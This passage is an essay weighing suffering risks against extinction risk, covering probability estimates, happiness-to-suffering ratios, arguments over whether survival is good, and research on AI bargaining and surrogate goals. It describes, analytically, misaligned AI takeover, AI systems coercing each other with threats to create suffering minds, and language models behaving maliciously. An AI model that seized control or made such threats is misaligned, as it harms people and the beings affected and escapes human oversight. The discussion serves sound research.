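The calculation in the third row is 0.2 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The shared condition might be that computers can suffer and that somebody builds enough of them to matter. Correlation makes little difference when the condition is fairly likely, and it removes most of the sum only when the condition is nearly as unlikely as the routes themselves.

A bigger error is to forget the condition altogether. Someone may imagine ten independent ways digital minds could suffer and judge each to be 1% likely, while assuming that digital minds exist and can feel. The chance of at least one happening would then be 9.6%, but if there is only a 20% chance that digital minds exist and can feel, it falls to 1.9%.

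The result also depends on how finely somebody divides the list. Splitting every route in two and giving each new route a 1% chance raises the total to 18% without any new evidence. Few people can tell by intuition whether an unprecedented event has a chance of 1% or 0.01%, yet with ten independent routes, the total would be 9.6% at the higher figure and 0.1% at the lower. A long list of scenarios shows that s-risks do not depend on one particular story, but it is little help in estimating their total probability without some reason for the number given to each scenario.

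Extinction has many routes too, including AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts was a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 10% chance of one related to AI. Having several routes makes s-risks more likely relative to extinction only if s-risks have more routes, or routes that overlap less.

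### Does anyone have to want the suffering?

Hardly anyone wants astronomical suffering, which is an obvious reason to think s-risks unlikely. 80,000 Hours mention that s-risks might be low because beings generally try to avoid pain and seek happiness. Daniel agrees that people are very unlikely to build an AI system whose ultimate goal is to create suffering, but he thinks malice accounts for only a tiny part of the risk. A system with a goal unrelated to suffering, such as making paperclips, might run subprograms as workers and steer them with something like pain, much as pain teaches a child not to touch a hot plate.

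Whether this makes s-risks likely depends on how often suffering is the most efficient way to achieve a goal. A superintelligent system might find a way to guide its workers without making them feel anything. If avoiding the suffering takes very few resources, even a very small concern for the workers would be enough for the system to avoid it, just as a slight attachment to humans might be enough for it to keep them alive. The worrying cases are those where suffering is useful and the system does not care about it at all.

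Factory farming is evidence that such cases occur, and it weakens the argument that progress makes suffering avoidable. Anaesthetics made surgery much less painful, and patients had every reason to ask for them, but hens can't ask for better cages. Technology makes suffering easier to prevent, but this helps only if someone with power wants to prevent it. 80,000 Hours points out that more advanced technology also lets people do more things, including terrible ones.

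Animal farming is an imperfect precedent because farmers could not buy chickens that grew without feeling anything, whereas digital workers might not need to feel. Slavery, which 80,000 Hours also lists as a precedent, shows that people can inflict suffering on a huge scale for profit, but its legal abolition shows that they can later turn against a profitable practice. None of these examples comes near the scale of an s-risk. They make it plausible that a large future would contain neglected victims, but they provide much less evidence about whether the victims' suffering would outweigh everything else in that future.

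Wild animal suffering is relevant to that second question. Someone who thinks it already outweighs the good on Earth has an example of a world that is bad on balance, and will more easily believe that a larger one could exist. But the same suffering can also be evidence that a world can contain enormous suffering and still be worthwhile, if one thinks life on Earth is good on balance. Wild animal suffering therefore raises the probability of a strict s-risk mostly for people who already think the world is bad on balance.

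Extreme suffering is also a rather specific outcome. A system with a random goal would probably fill the universe with something that has no feelings. DiGiovanni suggests in response that disvalue may be less complex than value, because many views agree that intense suffering is bad, while a flourishing future may need justice, beauty and other things besides happiness. If so, a vast bad future might be easier to reach by accident than a vast good one. But this argument only compares s-risks with utopia, and an empty universe is simpler than either, so extinction still looks more likely than both.

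S-risks may be more likely when an AI system nearly shares human values than when it shares none of them, since a system with no interest in people or animals has little reason to keep any alive. A system that obeys a cruel ruler, or that wants conscious beings to exist but misunderstands what is good for them, has more reason to create minds that suffer. The likelihood of s-risks therefore depends partly on how AI development goes wrong, and a higher chance of AI disaster does not proportionally raise the chance of every kind of s-risk.

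Baumann warns that most s-risks may be ones nobody has thought of, which is a reason to raise estimates of their likelihood somewhat. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people work on s-risks, so more routes to them may remain undiscovered than routes to extinction. But there may also be undiscovered safeguards and ways of going extinct, so the argument supports a wider range of estimates more clearly than a higher estimate.

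### Optimism, pessimism and repeated guesses

Even careful people may misjudge the odds of unprecedented events. Daniel warns that people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. Since nobody can recall an s-risk, they may underestimate the risk. Optimism may also lead to underestimates, because many people would rather not think about extreme suffering and so never estimate how likely it is.

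Vivid stories can raise people's estimates of how likely s-risks are. Daniel began his talk with an episode of the TV series *Black Mirror* in which a man makes an uploaded human mind endure months of solitary confinement within a few seconds. He said this exact scenario was virtually certain not to happen. Adding detail makes a story easier to picture but less probable. Someone who has spent years studying such scenarios might find them easy to imagine and therefore judge them more likely than the evidence warrants.

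Survey results can also depend on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard University a version of the AI researchers' question. The median answer before the event was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023. The two groups answered more than two years apart and the wording was slightly different, but according to the study, self-selection probably explains part of the gap. A survey of staff at s-risk organisations would probably have the same problem, because people join these organisations partly out of worry about s-risks. A survey of people who had never taken s-risks seriously might produce estimates that are too low.

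Agreement between estimates may be weak evidence, since people read each other's numbers. Michael Aird, who compiled a database of existential risk estimates (last updated in May 2023), warned that its entries are unlikely to be very independent. Language models are an extreme case. When researchers put the AI survey question to 241 of them, the median answer was 10% and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) explains that the answers probably reflected the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts. The answers are therefore no reason to be more confident in 10%.

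Some of these errors would affect estimates of both risks. If people underestimate all unprecedented disasters by a factor of five, the ratio between the s-risk and extinction estimates stays the same. Errors that affect s-risk estimates more, such as distaste for the subject or a specialist's familiarity with it, matter most for the comparison. Nobody has measured either, so there is no sound way to correct for them.

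### Is this Pascal's wager?

The case for working on s-risks can look like Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should follow religious commands even if they think God is unlikely to exist, because hell would be so terrible. Critics of s-risk work see similar reasoning in the claim that astronomical suffering deserves attention however improbable it is.

Daniel replies that Pascal's wager depends on an arbitrary choice. Pascal singled out one religion's hell, although nothing showed that it was more probable than the hells of rival religions, which might punish the behaviour he recommended. People concerned about s-risks instead use scientific theories and general knowledge of the world to judge how likely different futures are. Daniel thinks this can justify concluding that the risk is not negligible.

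This answers the charge of arbitrariness. Another part of the objection is that even a well-supported probability may be so small that it seems wrong to let it dominate a decision merely because the stakes are huge. In the three-outcome model, a 0.1% chance of an s-risk outcome with ws at 10 does not have this problem, since people insure themselves against less likely events. If the chance were one in a trillion, ws would have to be about 11 billion to give the same stakes overall. The case would rest almost entirely on a number nobody could check, and calling it Pascalian would be fair.

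In the earlier example, a $100,000 gift changed the probability of either catastrophe by about 1.4 in ten million, so anyone who rejects s-risk work because one person's effect on the probability is tiny must also reject most work on extinction. A better test is whether s-risk work still looks worthwhile at a modest value of ws. If s-risks are defined as outcomes worse than extinction, the answer depends on whether the probability that 80,000 Hours call "very low" is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

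### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasts of s-risks have no track record, and the events may be centuries away, so donors will not be able to check the forecasts in time to choose between donations. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that claims about extinction from AI should be falsifiable if they are to be scientific. Her objection applies at least as strongly to claims about s-risks.

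Extinction forecasts have no record of success either, but they are based on more evidence. Humans have lived for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone each year, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion, so the natural risk is probably lower. This evidence calls for some caution because only survivors can observe it, and it doesn't apply to risks from new technology.

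Forecasters can at least score predictions of smaller AI disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting, gave 70%. The next decade or two should show whether these groups were roughly right about such events, but not whether they can forecast extinction, because skill at predicting accidents may not carry over to events millions of times larger. S-risk researchers could make similar forecasts about early signs, such as whether companies build AI systems that may be sentient or whether governments protect them, but extrapolating from those signs to astronomical suffering would be even harder.

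Without such evidence, experts' estimates can differ enormously. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. In December 2024, a quarter of AI researchers gave extinction or extreme disempowerment a chance of 1% or less and a quarter gave it 25% or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. There is no comparable survey of s-risks, and no reason to expect researchers to agree more closely about them.

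This uncertainty directly affects the estimated value of the next dollar. In the earlier example, the chance of an s-risk outcome was 0.1%, and s-risk work was twice as valuable as extinction work with ws at 1 and 11 times as valuable with ws at 10. With all else equal, a 0.01% chance lowers these figures to 0.2 and 1.1, and a 1% chance raises them to about 20 and 125. Lowering the estimated chance of extinction from 10% to 2.5%, by excluding disempowerment as above, would multiply each figure by about four.

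## Does preventing extinction raise or lower expected suffering?

Preventing extinction makes a long future more likely, and a long future may contain suffering as well as happiness. In the three-outcome model, eliminating a 10% extinction risk would make each of the two survival outcomes a ninth more likely. The chance of a good future would rise from 89.9% to 99.9%, and the chance of an s-risk outcome from 0.1% to 0.11%. So preventing extinction raises expected suffering if nothing else changes and if extinction leaves no suffering behind. Both conditions are doubtful, and people who accept them still disagree about whether the good futures are worth the extra suffering.

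### Buying more lottery tickets

Althaus and Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, compare work to prevent extinction to buying lottery tickets whose prizes are possible futures. A few prizes are futures almost everyone would call a utopia. Others contain vast happiness along with some serious suffering, and the worst contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. Preventing extinction buys more tickets but doesn't change the mix of prizes. The more someone cares about preventing suffering relative to creating happiness, the less attractive the lottery becomes.

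Let H be the happiness we should expect if humanity survives, S the suffering we should expect, and w a moral view's exchange rate. The average ticket is then worth

H − wS,

which is positive only if

H/S > w.

Althaus and Gloor's condition is that work to prevent extinction is good on a given view only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering exceeds that view's exchange rate between the two. In the worked case, if a good future contains as much happiness as an s-risk outcome contains suffering, the ratio is 89.9 to 0.1, or about 900 to 1. The ratio falls quickly as s-risks become more likely.

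| Chance of an s-risk outcome (extinction at 10%) | Happiness per unit of suffering | The same, if good futures also contain 1 unit of suffering per 100 of happiness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 90 |
| 1% | 89 | 47 |
| 10% | 8 | 7.4 |
| 45% | 1 | 0.99 |

Gloor has since suggested that people will in practice prioritize preventing bad futures if they consider reducing extreme suffering 100, or maybe 1,000, times more important than creating the best possible happiness. The worked case, at 900 to 1, falls between those figures, so someone with an exchange rate of 100 should welcome extinction work, while someone with a rate of 1,000 should not. If the s-risk outcome held ten times as much suffering, the ratio would be 90 and both would reject the lottery. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would reject it at any ratio.

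The last column shows how much the ratio depends on good futures containing very little suffering. If they contain one unit of suffering for every 100 of happiness, the ratio cannot exceed 100, however unlikely s-risk outcomes are. With an s-risk chance of 0.1%, about nine-tenths of the expected suffering would then come from futures that most people would call good.

Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists privately put the ratio of expected future happiness to expected suffering at 1,000,000 to 1. They think this is far too high, because such confidence would need enormous evidence and leaves little room for causes of suffering that nobody has thought of. They accept that the ratio is above one, and plausibly quite a bit above, if equally intense happiness and suffering count equally. But most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures with vast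 happiness, so the future is less likely to be good than the average suggests. Gloor guesses that a future with close to the maximum possible happiness is about 40 times less likely than the wide range of futures in which civilisation spreads through space but achieves much less.

Some people doubt that anyone can estimate the ratio. Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we appear to be significantly or even completely ignorant of the long-term future's net value. That matters more for extinction work than for most causes because, as the Sentience Institute points out, the priority people give it depends on assuming that survival and expansion into space have a highly positive expected value.

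### The case that survival is good on balance

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) tried to estimate the value of survival in several ways. They assumed that nearly all the value at stake lies in futures where our descendants settle space, since those futures contain by far the most beings.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz started by asking what would happen if today's world spread to other planets. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals probably have bad lives, and insects and spiders outnumber humans by between 100 million and 10 billion to one. The future's value came out positive when they weighted animals by their number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a millionth as much under the first rule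 but a thousandth as much under the second, and there are enough insects for that difference to reverse the result. They did not consider either result conclusive, because several other assumptions in the model were equally uncertain.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is that future people, or whatever replaces them, might value what we would value after long reflection, things we are indifferent to, or exactly what we think is bad, and that the last possibility seems by far the least likely. For example, an AI system built to maximise the number of paperclips would pursue something we are indifferent to, but it would have no particular objection to flourishing lives. They therefore expect future agents to devote far more resources to deliberately improving the lives of others than to deliberately worsening them.

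Suffering that arises as a side effect is a problem for this argument, as factory farming shows. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that minds created to be happy would probably contain much more welfare, for the same resources, than working minds would contain suffering. A small share of resources spent on happy minds could therefore outweigh the suffering of many working minds. But minds created to suffer, perhaps to carry out a threat, would produce suffering just as efficiently. The reply also assumes that one being's happiness can make up for another's suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that settling space looks bad on views that give strong priority to preventing suffering.

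Brauner and Grosse-Holz also offer arguments for people with suffering-focused views. Human extinction would not end the suffering of wild animals, which could continue for hundreds of millions of years. If humanity survives, people might one day relieve that suffering, much as they already vaccinate some wild animals. There may also be suffering elsewhere in the universe that only a technological civilisation could reduce, or other things we would come to care about if we understood more. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this highly speculative, but if there is already a great deal of suffering, human extinction would not guarantee the best outcome even on a suffering-focused view.

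Efforts to prevent extinction often also prevent smaller catastrophes and encourage countries to cooperate. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, argues that these side effects could make such efforts worthwhile even if the future would be worse than extinction.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought that targeted work to prevent extinction from causes other than AI was roughly neutral even on the most sceptical view they could construct, and extremely good on views that value creating happy beings.

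### DiGiovanni's critique

DiGiovanni replied that the expected value of preventing extinction is not reliably positive. In *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, Pilz, Bergman and colleagues recommend his reply and explain why the value could be negative.

Part of the disagreement is moral. DiGiovanni compares two worlds. In the first, a large population lives in perfect happiness. The second contains any number of people in unrelieved torment and a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If happiness and suffering simply add up, the second world is better as long as it has enough of the barely worthwhile lives. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. DiGiovanni thinks that avoiding it is a good reason to hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh sufficiently intense suffering.

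That position also has awkward results, since it can rank a mediocre world above a nearly perfect one that carries a tiny chance of a single unbearable experience. DiGiovanni answers that tiny probabilities of enormous stakes also cause trouble for other moral theories. He claims only that people who work on extinction should take his view more seriously than they do, not that he has proved it.

DiGiovanni also disputes several of the factual claims. Survivors might help wild animals on Earth, but they might also take wildlife to other planets or simulate it. If there is a 0.0001% chance that they do so on the scale of a million Earths, the expected result is one extra Earth's worth of wildlife, which cancels everything they could achieve by ending wild animal suffering here. DiGiovanni chose these numbers for illustration and calls them conservative, but there is no evidence to establish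 the right values, and if either were ten times lower, the expected benefit would outweigh the expected harm. The example does show that we can infer little from the amount of wild animal suffering on Earth about whether survival would reduce the total.

The argument about relieving suffering elsewhere is just as sensitive to its assumptions. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's rough calculation assumed that future agents would spend 40 times as many resources on helping others as on harming them. DiGiovanni thinks 10 to 1 is the most we can assume, because people may regard spreading life as a form of help even when it creates more extreme suffering. Neither figure comes from data, but with 10 in place of 40, the calculation implies that survivors would cause more suffering than they relieved.

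### Who settles space if we do not?

If humanity died out, another civilisation might still spread through space, since another species might evolve intelligence on Earth or aliens might arrive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think we should expect such a civilisation to share fewer of our values than our descendants would. People who expect human space settlement to go badly should therefore expect settlement by others to go even worse, which gives them a reason to want humanity to survive.

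DiGiovanni turned this into a test. Let p be the chance that someone else settles space if we go extinct, and let x be how many times more suffering they would cause than our descendants would. Extinction then leads to px times the suffering that human settlement would have caused, so human survival lowers expected suffering only if

px > 1, or x > 1/p.

The others would have to cause more than twice as much suffering if p is 50%, and more than ten times as much if p is 10%. A new species on Earth would probably need millions of years to reach our level of technology. By then, less of the universe would be within reach, which lowers x.

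If other civilisations would certainly fill the same space and treat other minds about as well as our descendants would, p and x are both 1 and our survival makes little difference to total happiness or suffering. The Existence Neutrality Hypothesis holds that survival matters little for this reason. If it is right, improving how our civilisation behaves is worth far more than making it more likely to exist.

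DiGiovanni's test also applies to disasters that do not kill everyone, where the survivors' descendants are the other settlers, and to an AI system that outlives humanity.

| Disaster averted | Who might settle space instead | Chance that they do (p) | Suffering they would have to cause for prevention to lower the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that would certainly kill everyone | Another species or aliens | 10%, for illustration | More than 10 times as much as our descendants |
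| A very large pandemic or nuclear war, with or without survivors | Mostly the survivors' descendants | 80–93%, as Gloor estimates | At least 8–25% more |
| A takeover by misaligned AI | The AI system | Close to 100%, for illustration | Any amount more |

"Preventing extinction" therefore covers projects with very different effects on suffering.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

Most pandemics and nuclear wars, even terrible ones, would leave some people alive. Gloor thinks there is an 80–93% chance that such a catastrophe would delay the settlement of space without stopping it, and that most of the remaining chance comes from rare disasters that kill everyone. A delay matters little over cosmic timescales unless it lasts for millions of years. In that case, preventing the catastrophe mainly means that the present civilisation settles space instead of a rebuilt one.

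Preventing a catastrophe that humanity would survive lowers total suffering if the rebuilt civilisation would cause even slightly more suffering than ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give some reasons why it might. Scarcity and hostility after a war could lead to a reckless race to build advanced AI. Values could also get worse, because the social progress of the last few centuries is unusual in human history and nobody understands its causes well enough to be confident that it would happen again. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing such catastrophes has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction.

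On the other hand, a civilisation that had collapsed once might be more careful the second time. With fewer fossil fuels left, it might also develop more slowly and spread power more evenly. Gloor still thinks the rebuilt world would more likely be worse than better, but he isn't confident. Overall, he tentatively concludes that preventing these catastrophes slightly increases s-risks. This implies that the rebuilt world would not be bad enough to offset the higher chance of space settlement that comes with prevention. The effect is so small that people with suffering-focused views have little reason to support or oppose this work.

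People focused on s-risks probably have more reason to prevent nuclear war than the most lethal pandemics. A war is more likely to leave survivors, and the conflict that causes it is itself a danger if they go on to build powerful AI. Diplomacy that prevents the war also reduces that danger. A pandemic engineered to kill everyone would leave nobody to rebuild civilisation, so the main argument for preventing it has to be that it would kill eight billion people and end humanity's future, which is more than enough reason for nearly everybody but is unrelated to s-risks.

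The effect on expected suffering depends on how extinction is prevented as well as on which disaster threatens to cause it. Althaus and Gloor suspect that shelters could make the future worse on average, because they help humanity survive a catastrophe without preventing the damage to its values and politics. Gloor has a similar worry about any project that makes recovery after a collapse more likely. Yet he notes that some projects, such as developing emergency foods, may only speed up a recovery that would have happened anyway. People who recovered quickly, with more of their institutions intact, might build a safer world than people who had to start again from very little.

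DiGiovanni accepts that preventing catastrophes that damage global cooperation could be a promising way to reduce suffering. But he points out that people who work on extinction often choose risks because those risks might kill everyone, and pay less attention to disasters that humanity would survive. For anyone who mainly wants to prevent a damaged civilisation from taking over the future, it would make more sense to work on that directly.

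### When AI outlives humanity

Extinction caused by AI differs from the other cases because it would not stop the spread of technology. A system with almost any large goal could use more energy and materials, so it would have a reason to settle space. It might create workers or simulations that suffer. Several competing AI systems could be worse than one. Gloor suggests that constantly modelling clever rivals under time pressure may require the kind of mental processes that produce feelings.

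With p close to 1, the question is whether the AI system would cause more suffering than our descendants would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that, on nearly all moral views, a future based on human values would be better than one shaped by an AI system with arbitrary goals. Gloor agrees that successfully aligning an AI system, so that it reliably pursues goals its makers would endorse, could prevent most of the suffering in an AI-controlled future. A system whose goals included reducing suffering would use slightly less efficient workers or coarser simulations to avoid causing it.

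DiGiovanni is less sure, and very tentatively suggests that a misaligned system might cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Humans like living things and want more of them. They might simulate wild nature because they find it beautiful, or fill virtual worlds with characters who can feel. Most AI systems with arbitrary goals would not share this preference and would create minds only when those minds were useful.

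Which view is right depends on whether most future suffering would come from indifference or from badly informed enthusiasm for life. Indifference is the more familiar cause, as in factory farming. If slight concern is enough to prevent suffering that is a side effect, control by humans with only slight concern would be far better than control by a system with none. The comparison therefore depends less on how good human values are than on whether they will have any influence over how powerful people and systems treat the minds they use.

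### Near misses

Work on alignment may produce a near miss, a system with almost the right goals, instead of a perfectly aligned one. If an AI system meant to create as many happy minds as possible learns to create minds but not to make them happy, it could cause far more suffering than a paperclip maximiser would.

Near misses can happen without technical mistakes. If a society gave everyone a share of the universe to use as they liked, sadists could use theirs to cause suffering. An AI system could lock in a definition of suffering that leaves out minds we would later have come to care about, such as simple insect-like programs. Even a perfectly aligned system could make things worse by giving an unaligned rival a target for threats.

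How far near misses undermine alignment work depends on how common and how bad they are. Suppose one in ten of the misaligned outcomes that alignment work prevents becomes a near miss, and the rest become successes with no suffering. The work would then increase suffering overall only if a near miss contained more than ten times as much suffering as the misaligned outcome it replaced. If successes contained half as much suffering as misaligned outcomes, the threshold would fall to 5.5 times.

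Gloor expects most technical failures of this kind to cause about as much suffering as ordinary misalignment, and a few to be exceptionally bad. He judges alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for suffering-focused views when researchers pay little attention to these failures, and strongly positive when they try hard to avoid them. People who work on s-risks can therefore ask AI safety researchers to make that effort. Without it, money spent on preventing extinction from AI may not reduce s-risks, even though both dangers involve the same technology.

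### Can we leave the decision to our descendants?

Someone who is unsure about these questions might prefer to keep humanity's options open. Our descendants will know more than we do, and if they conclude that settling space would create too much suffering, they can stay on Earth, whereas extinction can't be undone. On this argument, even someone who thinks suffering-focused views are probably right should give priority to preventing extinction.

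Gloor answers that our descendants are most likely to use the option of not settling space where it is least needed. Descendants who would forgo settlement for moral reasons are thoughtful and compassionate, and they would probably have settled space carefully anyway. Most of the expected suffering comes from futures where careless or cruel agents are in charge, or where nobody is in control, and in those futures nobody will forgo settlement for moral reasons.

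For example, suppose our successors are equally likely to be careful or careless, and settling space would lead to 1 unit of suffering under careful successors and 99 units under careless ones. If the careful successors choose not to settle but the careless ones always do, the option not to settle removes only 1% of the expected suffering.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz largely agree. They add that a whole civilisation would have to refrain from settling space, since a single group that left could start doing so. When they modelled a future whose value probably lay between −0.9 and 0.9, the option not to settle added only 0.07. Rozendal's thesis draws on the same argument in the section *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*.

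The option still has some value because careful successors might discover that we had misjudged the problem, perhaps because the universe already contains far more suffering than we thought, and only survivors could act on that discovery. Gloor thinks this makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important for people who are seriously torn between moral views. He doesn't think it makes preventing extinction the top priority for someone who sees only a small chance that creating happy lives is very important.

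### Knutsson on who bears the risk

All the arguments so far add up good and bad outcomes. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), Knutsson, of Stockholm University and the Center for Reducing Suffering, instead considers what makes it wrong to expose other people to risk. He argues that imposing a risk needs a justification, and that greater benefits to others are not enough. Imposing a risk is especially hard to justify when the possible harm is extreme, the people at risk have not consented, and somebody else would get the benefit.

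He also distinguishes relieving something bad from providing what he calls a pure benefit, which reduces nothing bad. Driving a little too fast to get an injured person to hospital can be right even though it slightly endangers pedestrians, but it would not be right to drive that way to intensify someone's pleasure.

Knutsson thinks that creating a vast happy population in space resembles the second case. Nothing bad would happen to the happy people if they never existed. If the future went wrong, the people who suffered would be different from those who would have been happy if it had gone well, so they would have been put at risk for others' benefit without being asked. He compares a future without these happy people to a lifeless planet, which he does not regard as a disaster.

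Knutsson thinks the deaths and suffering involved in extinction matter a great deal as personal disasters, meaning disasters for each individual. He concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least not increase it. Preventing wars would meet this condition, but a rapid push to settle space in the hope of making humanity harder to destroy might not.

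This analysis has the advantage of not needing an estimate of H/S, which is very uncertain. However, it relies heavily on the idea that giving someone a good life is only a pure benefit. Parents also expose a child to a risk of terrible suffering without consent, and most people don't think this is wrong if the child will probably have a good life. Knutsson might reply that parents create a single person who both bears the risk and gets the benefit, whereas different futures would contain different people. But which child a couple has also depends on when they conceive, so the distinction is less clear than it looks.

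Others think that humanity's existence has value in itself, apart from the welfare of future people. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo describes theorists who hold this view. Knutsson is suspicious of such values when pursuing them involves severe suffering, and compares this to sacrificing innocent people for national glory.

### Why these authors oppose seeking extinction

The leading writers who hold or defend suffering-focused views deny that these views recommend causing extinction, even if survival raises expected suffering. DiGiovanni claims only that people may reasonably work on something other than preventing extinction.

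He argues that any such attempt would badly discredit the effort to reduce suffering, betray the many people whose values and lives depend on humanity continuing, and increase the risk of catastrophes that fall short of extinction. This last risk is particularly serious because, by Gloor's estimates, most large catastrophes would leave survivors who would probably rebuild under worse conditions. The likely result would therefore be mass death followed by a more dangerous future. DiGiovanni adds that common sense and uncertainty about ethics weigh strongly against extreme actions.

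Gloor also thinks that morality includes duties to respect other people's goals as well as to prevent suffering. Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, and someone who gives great weight to suffering can still have a duty to respect that wish. He concludes that people with suffering-focused views should not increase extinction risks and should look for ways to reduce suffering that others can support.

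### Moral uncertainty and the case for cooperation

Few people are certain which exchange rate is right. A natural response is to average over the views one finds plausible, but the average depends on how one puts the views on a common scale, and the views themselves don't settle that. In the worked case, with 899 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, suppose someone is evenly split between an exchange rate of 1 and one of 10,000. If a unit of happiness is worth the same on both views, survival is worth 898 on the first and −9,101 on the second, so the average is strongly negative. If a unit of suffering is equally bad on both views, survival is worth 898 on the first and −0.9 on the second, so the average is strongly positive.

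Althaus and Gloor suggest using a moral parliament, in which each view gets imaginary delegates in proportion to how plausible it seems, and the delegates bargain with one another. Delegates who care most about suffering could accept work to prevent extinction in exchange for safeguards against the worst futures, which would require little sacrifice from the other delegates. This avoids choosing a common scale, but the outcome depends on how one imagines the bargaining.

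Real people can bargain in the same way even if they have no doubts about their own values. Althaus and Gloor argue that people worried about s-risks should complement efforts to secure humanity's survival by addressing what could go wrong. Both camps have reasons to support international cooperation, better political institutions and AI safety work that avoids near misses. Working against each other would waste money that could go to these shared aims. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) suggests debating whether any work to improve the future has as much moral support as preventing extinction. Work that both camps support would be the obvious candidate.

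Gloor also recommends pairing extinction work with some targeted s-risk work, to make up for any harm the extinction work does from a suffering-focused point of view. In the worked case, an extra $1 billion for extinction work lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and makes every survival outcome, including the s-risk outcome, about 0.11% more likely than before. If doubling the $10 million s-risk budget removes 1% of the s-risk, about $800,000 of extra s-risk work would cancel that increase. If s-risk work is ten times less tractable, cancelling it would take about $12 million, little more than 1% of the extra $1 billion.

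These sums do not depend on how likely s-risks are, because extinction work raises the probability of s-risks by the same proportion whether that probability starts at 0.1% or 10%. But if s-risk work achieves nothing, no amount of money will compensate people with suffering-focused views for the extra suffering they expect.

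## What can be done about s-risks from AI, and does it work?

The comparison so far has assumed that extra work can lower s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk is the best test of that assumption, because it looks for work aimed specifically at s-risks. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes the two programmes it now concentrates on. In one, researchers look for ways to keep conflicts between AI systems from ending in catastrophe, and in the other, they study how language models come to behave maliciously. Both mainly concern agential s-risks, in which the harm is deliberate. If most future suffering is instead a side effect, such as the suffering of digital workers whose welfare nobody considers, neither programme would do much to prevent it.

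### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

Someone who makes a threat usually hopes never to carry it out, because doing so has downsides and often gains them nothing once the target has refused. But nobody would believe a threatener who always backed down, so an AI system might commit itself in advance to following through, for example by handing the negotiation to a second system that cannot change its instructions.

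The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda gives an example of how this goes wrong. Two AI systems are dividing a resource. Each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it but sees the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may commit to demands that add up to 120%. Each has a reason to make its commitment unconditional, even though promising to drop its demand if the two turn out to be incompatible might seem safer, because a system known to drop its demands invites others to ask for more.

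If the systems have threatened to create suffering minds, as in the earlier example, a breakdown like this could cause an s-risk.

### Surrogate goals

One proposed remedy is for an agent to add a harmless "surrogate goal" to its real ones, in the hope that anyone who wants to threaten it will target that goal instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann named it a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

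Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give a commercial example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking the business unless the agent withdraws from a local market. Suppose Bob has made his agent care exactly as much about Alice burning $100 as about the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn $100 instead, which would cost her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

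This protects Bob without weakening Alice's position. A policy of never giving in would weaken it, which would give her a reason to resist the policy or to make her threat before Bob could adopt it. But Alice has to believe the agent really cares about burnt money. If she suspects it is pretending, she will go back to the adverts.

The threatener also has no reason to choose the harmless surrogate threat over the real one if both work equally well. Bob, her target, can make his agent slightly readier to give in to surrogate threats, but he may not know how much readier it needs to be. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that threateners and targets rarely know exactly how attractive the different threats are.

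Erring on the side of generosity has a price, which *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) works out. Let T be the harm a threat would do to the target's goals, C the cost to the threatener of carrying it out, and α the credibility of the threat, from 0 to 1. Compared with a breakdown in bargaining, a deal in which the target hands over R leaves the target better off by αT − R and the threatener better off by αC + R. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of how two parties divide a gain, maximises the product of the two. This gives

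R = α(T − C)/2.

Suppose the threat is fully credible, T is 10 and C is 4. The target then hands over 3. If the threatener loses only 2 by carrying out the surrogate threat, the target hands over 4. A surrogate goal that is too tempting to threaten protects the target from the worst outcome but makes it hand over more in ordinary deals. Someone mainly worried about astronomical suffering may accept this, but an AI system with other priorities may not.

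### The Demand Game

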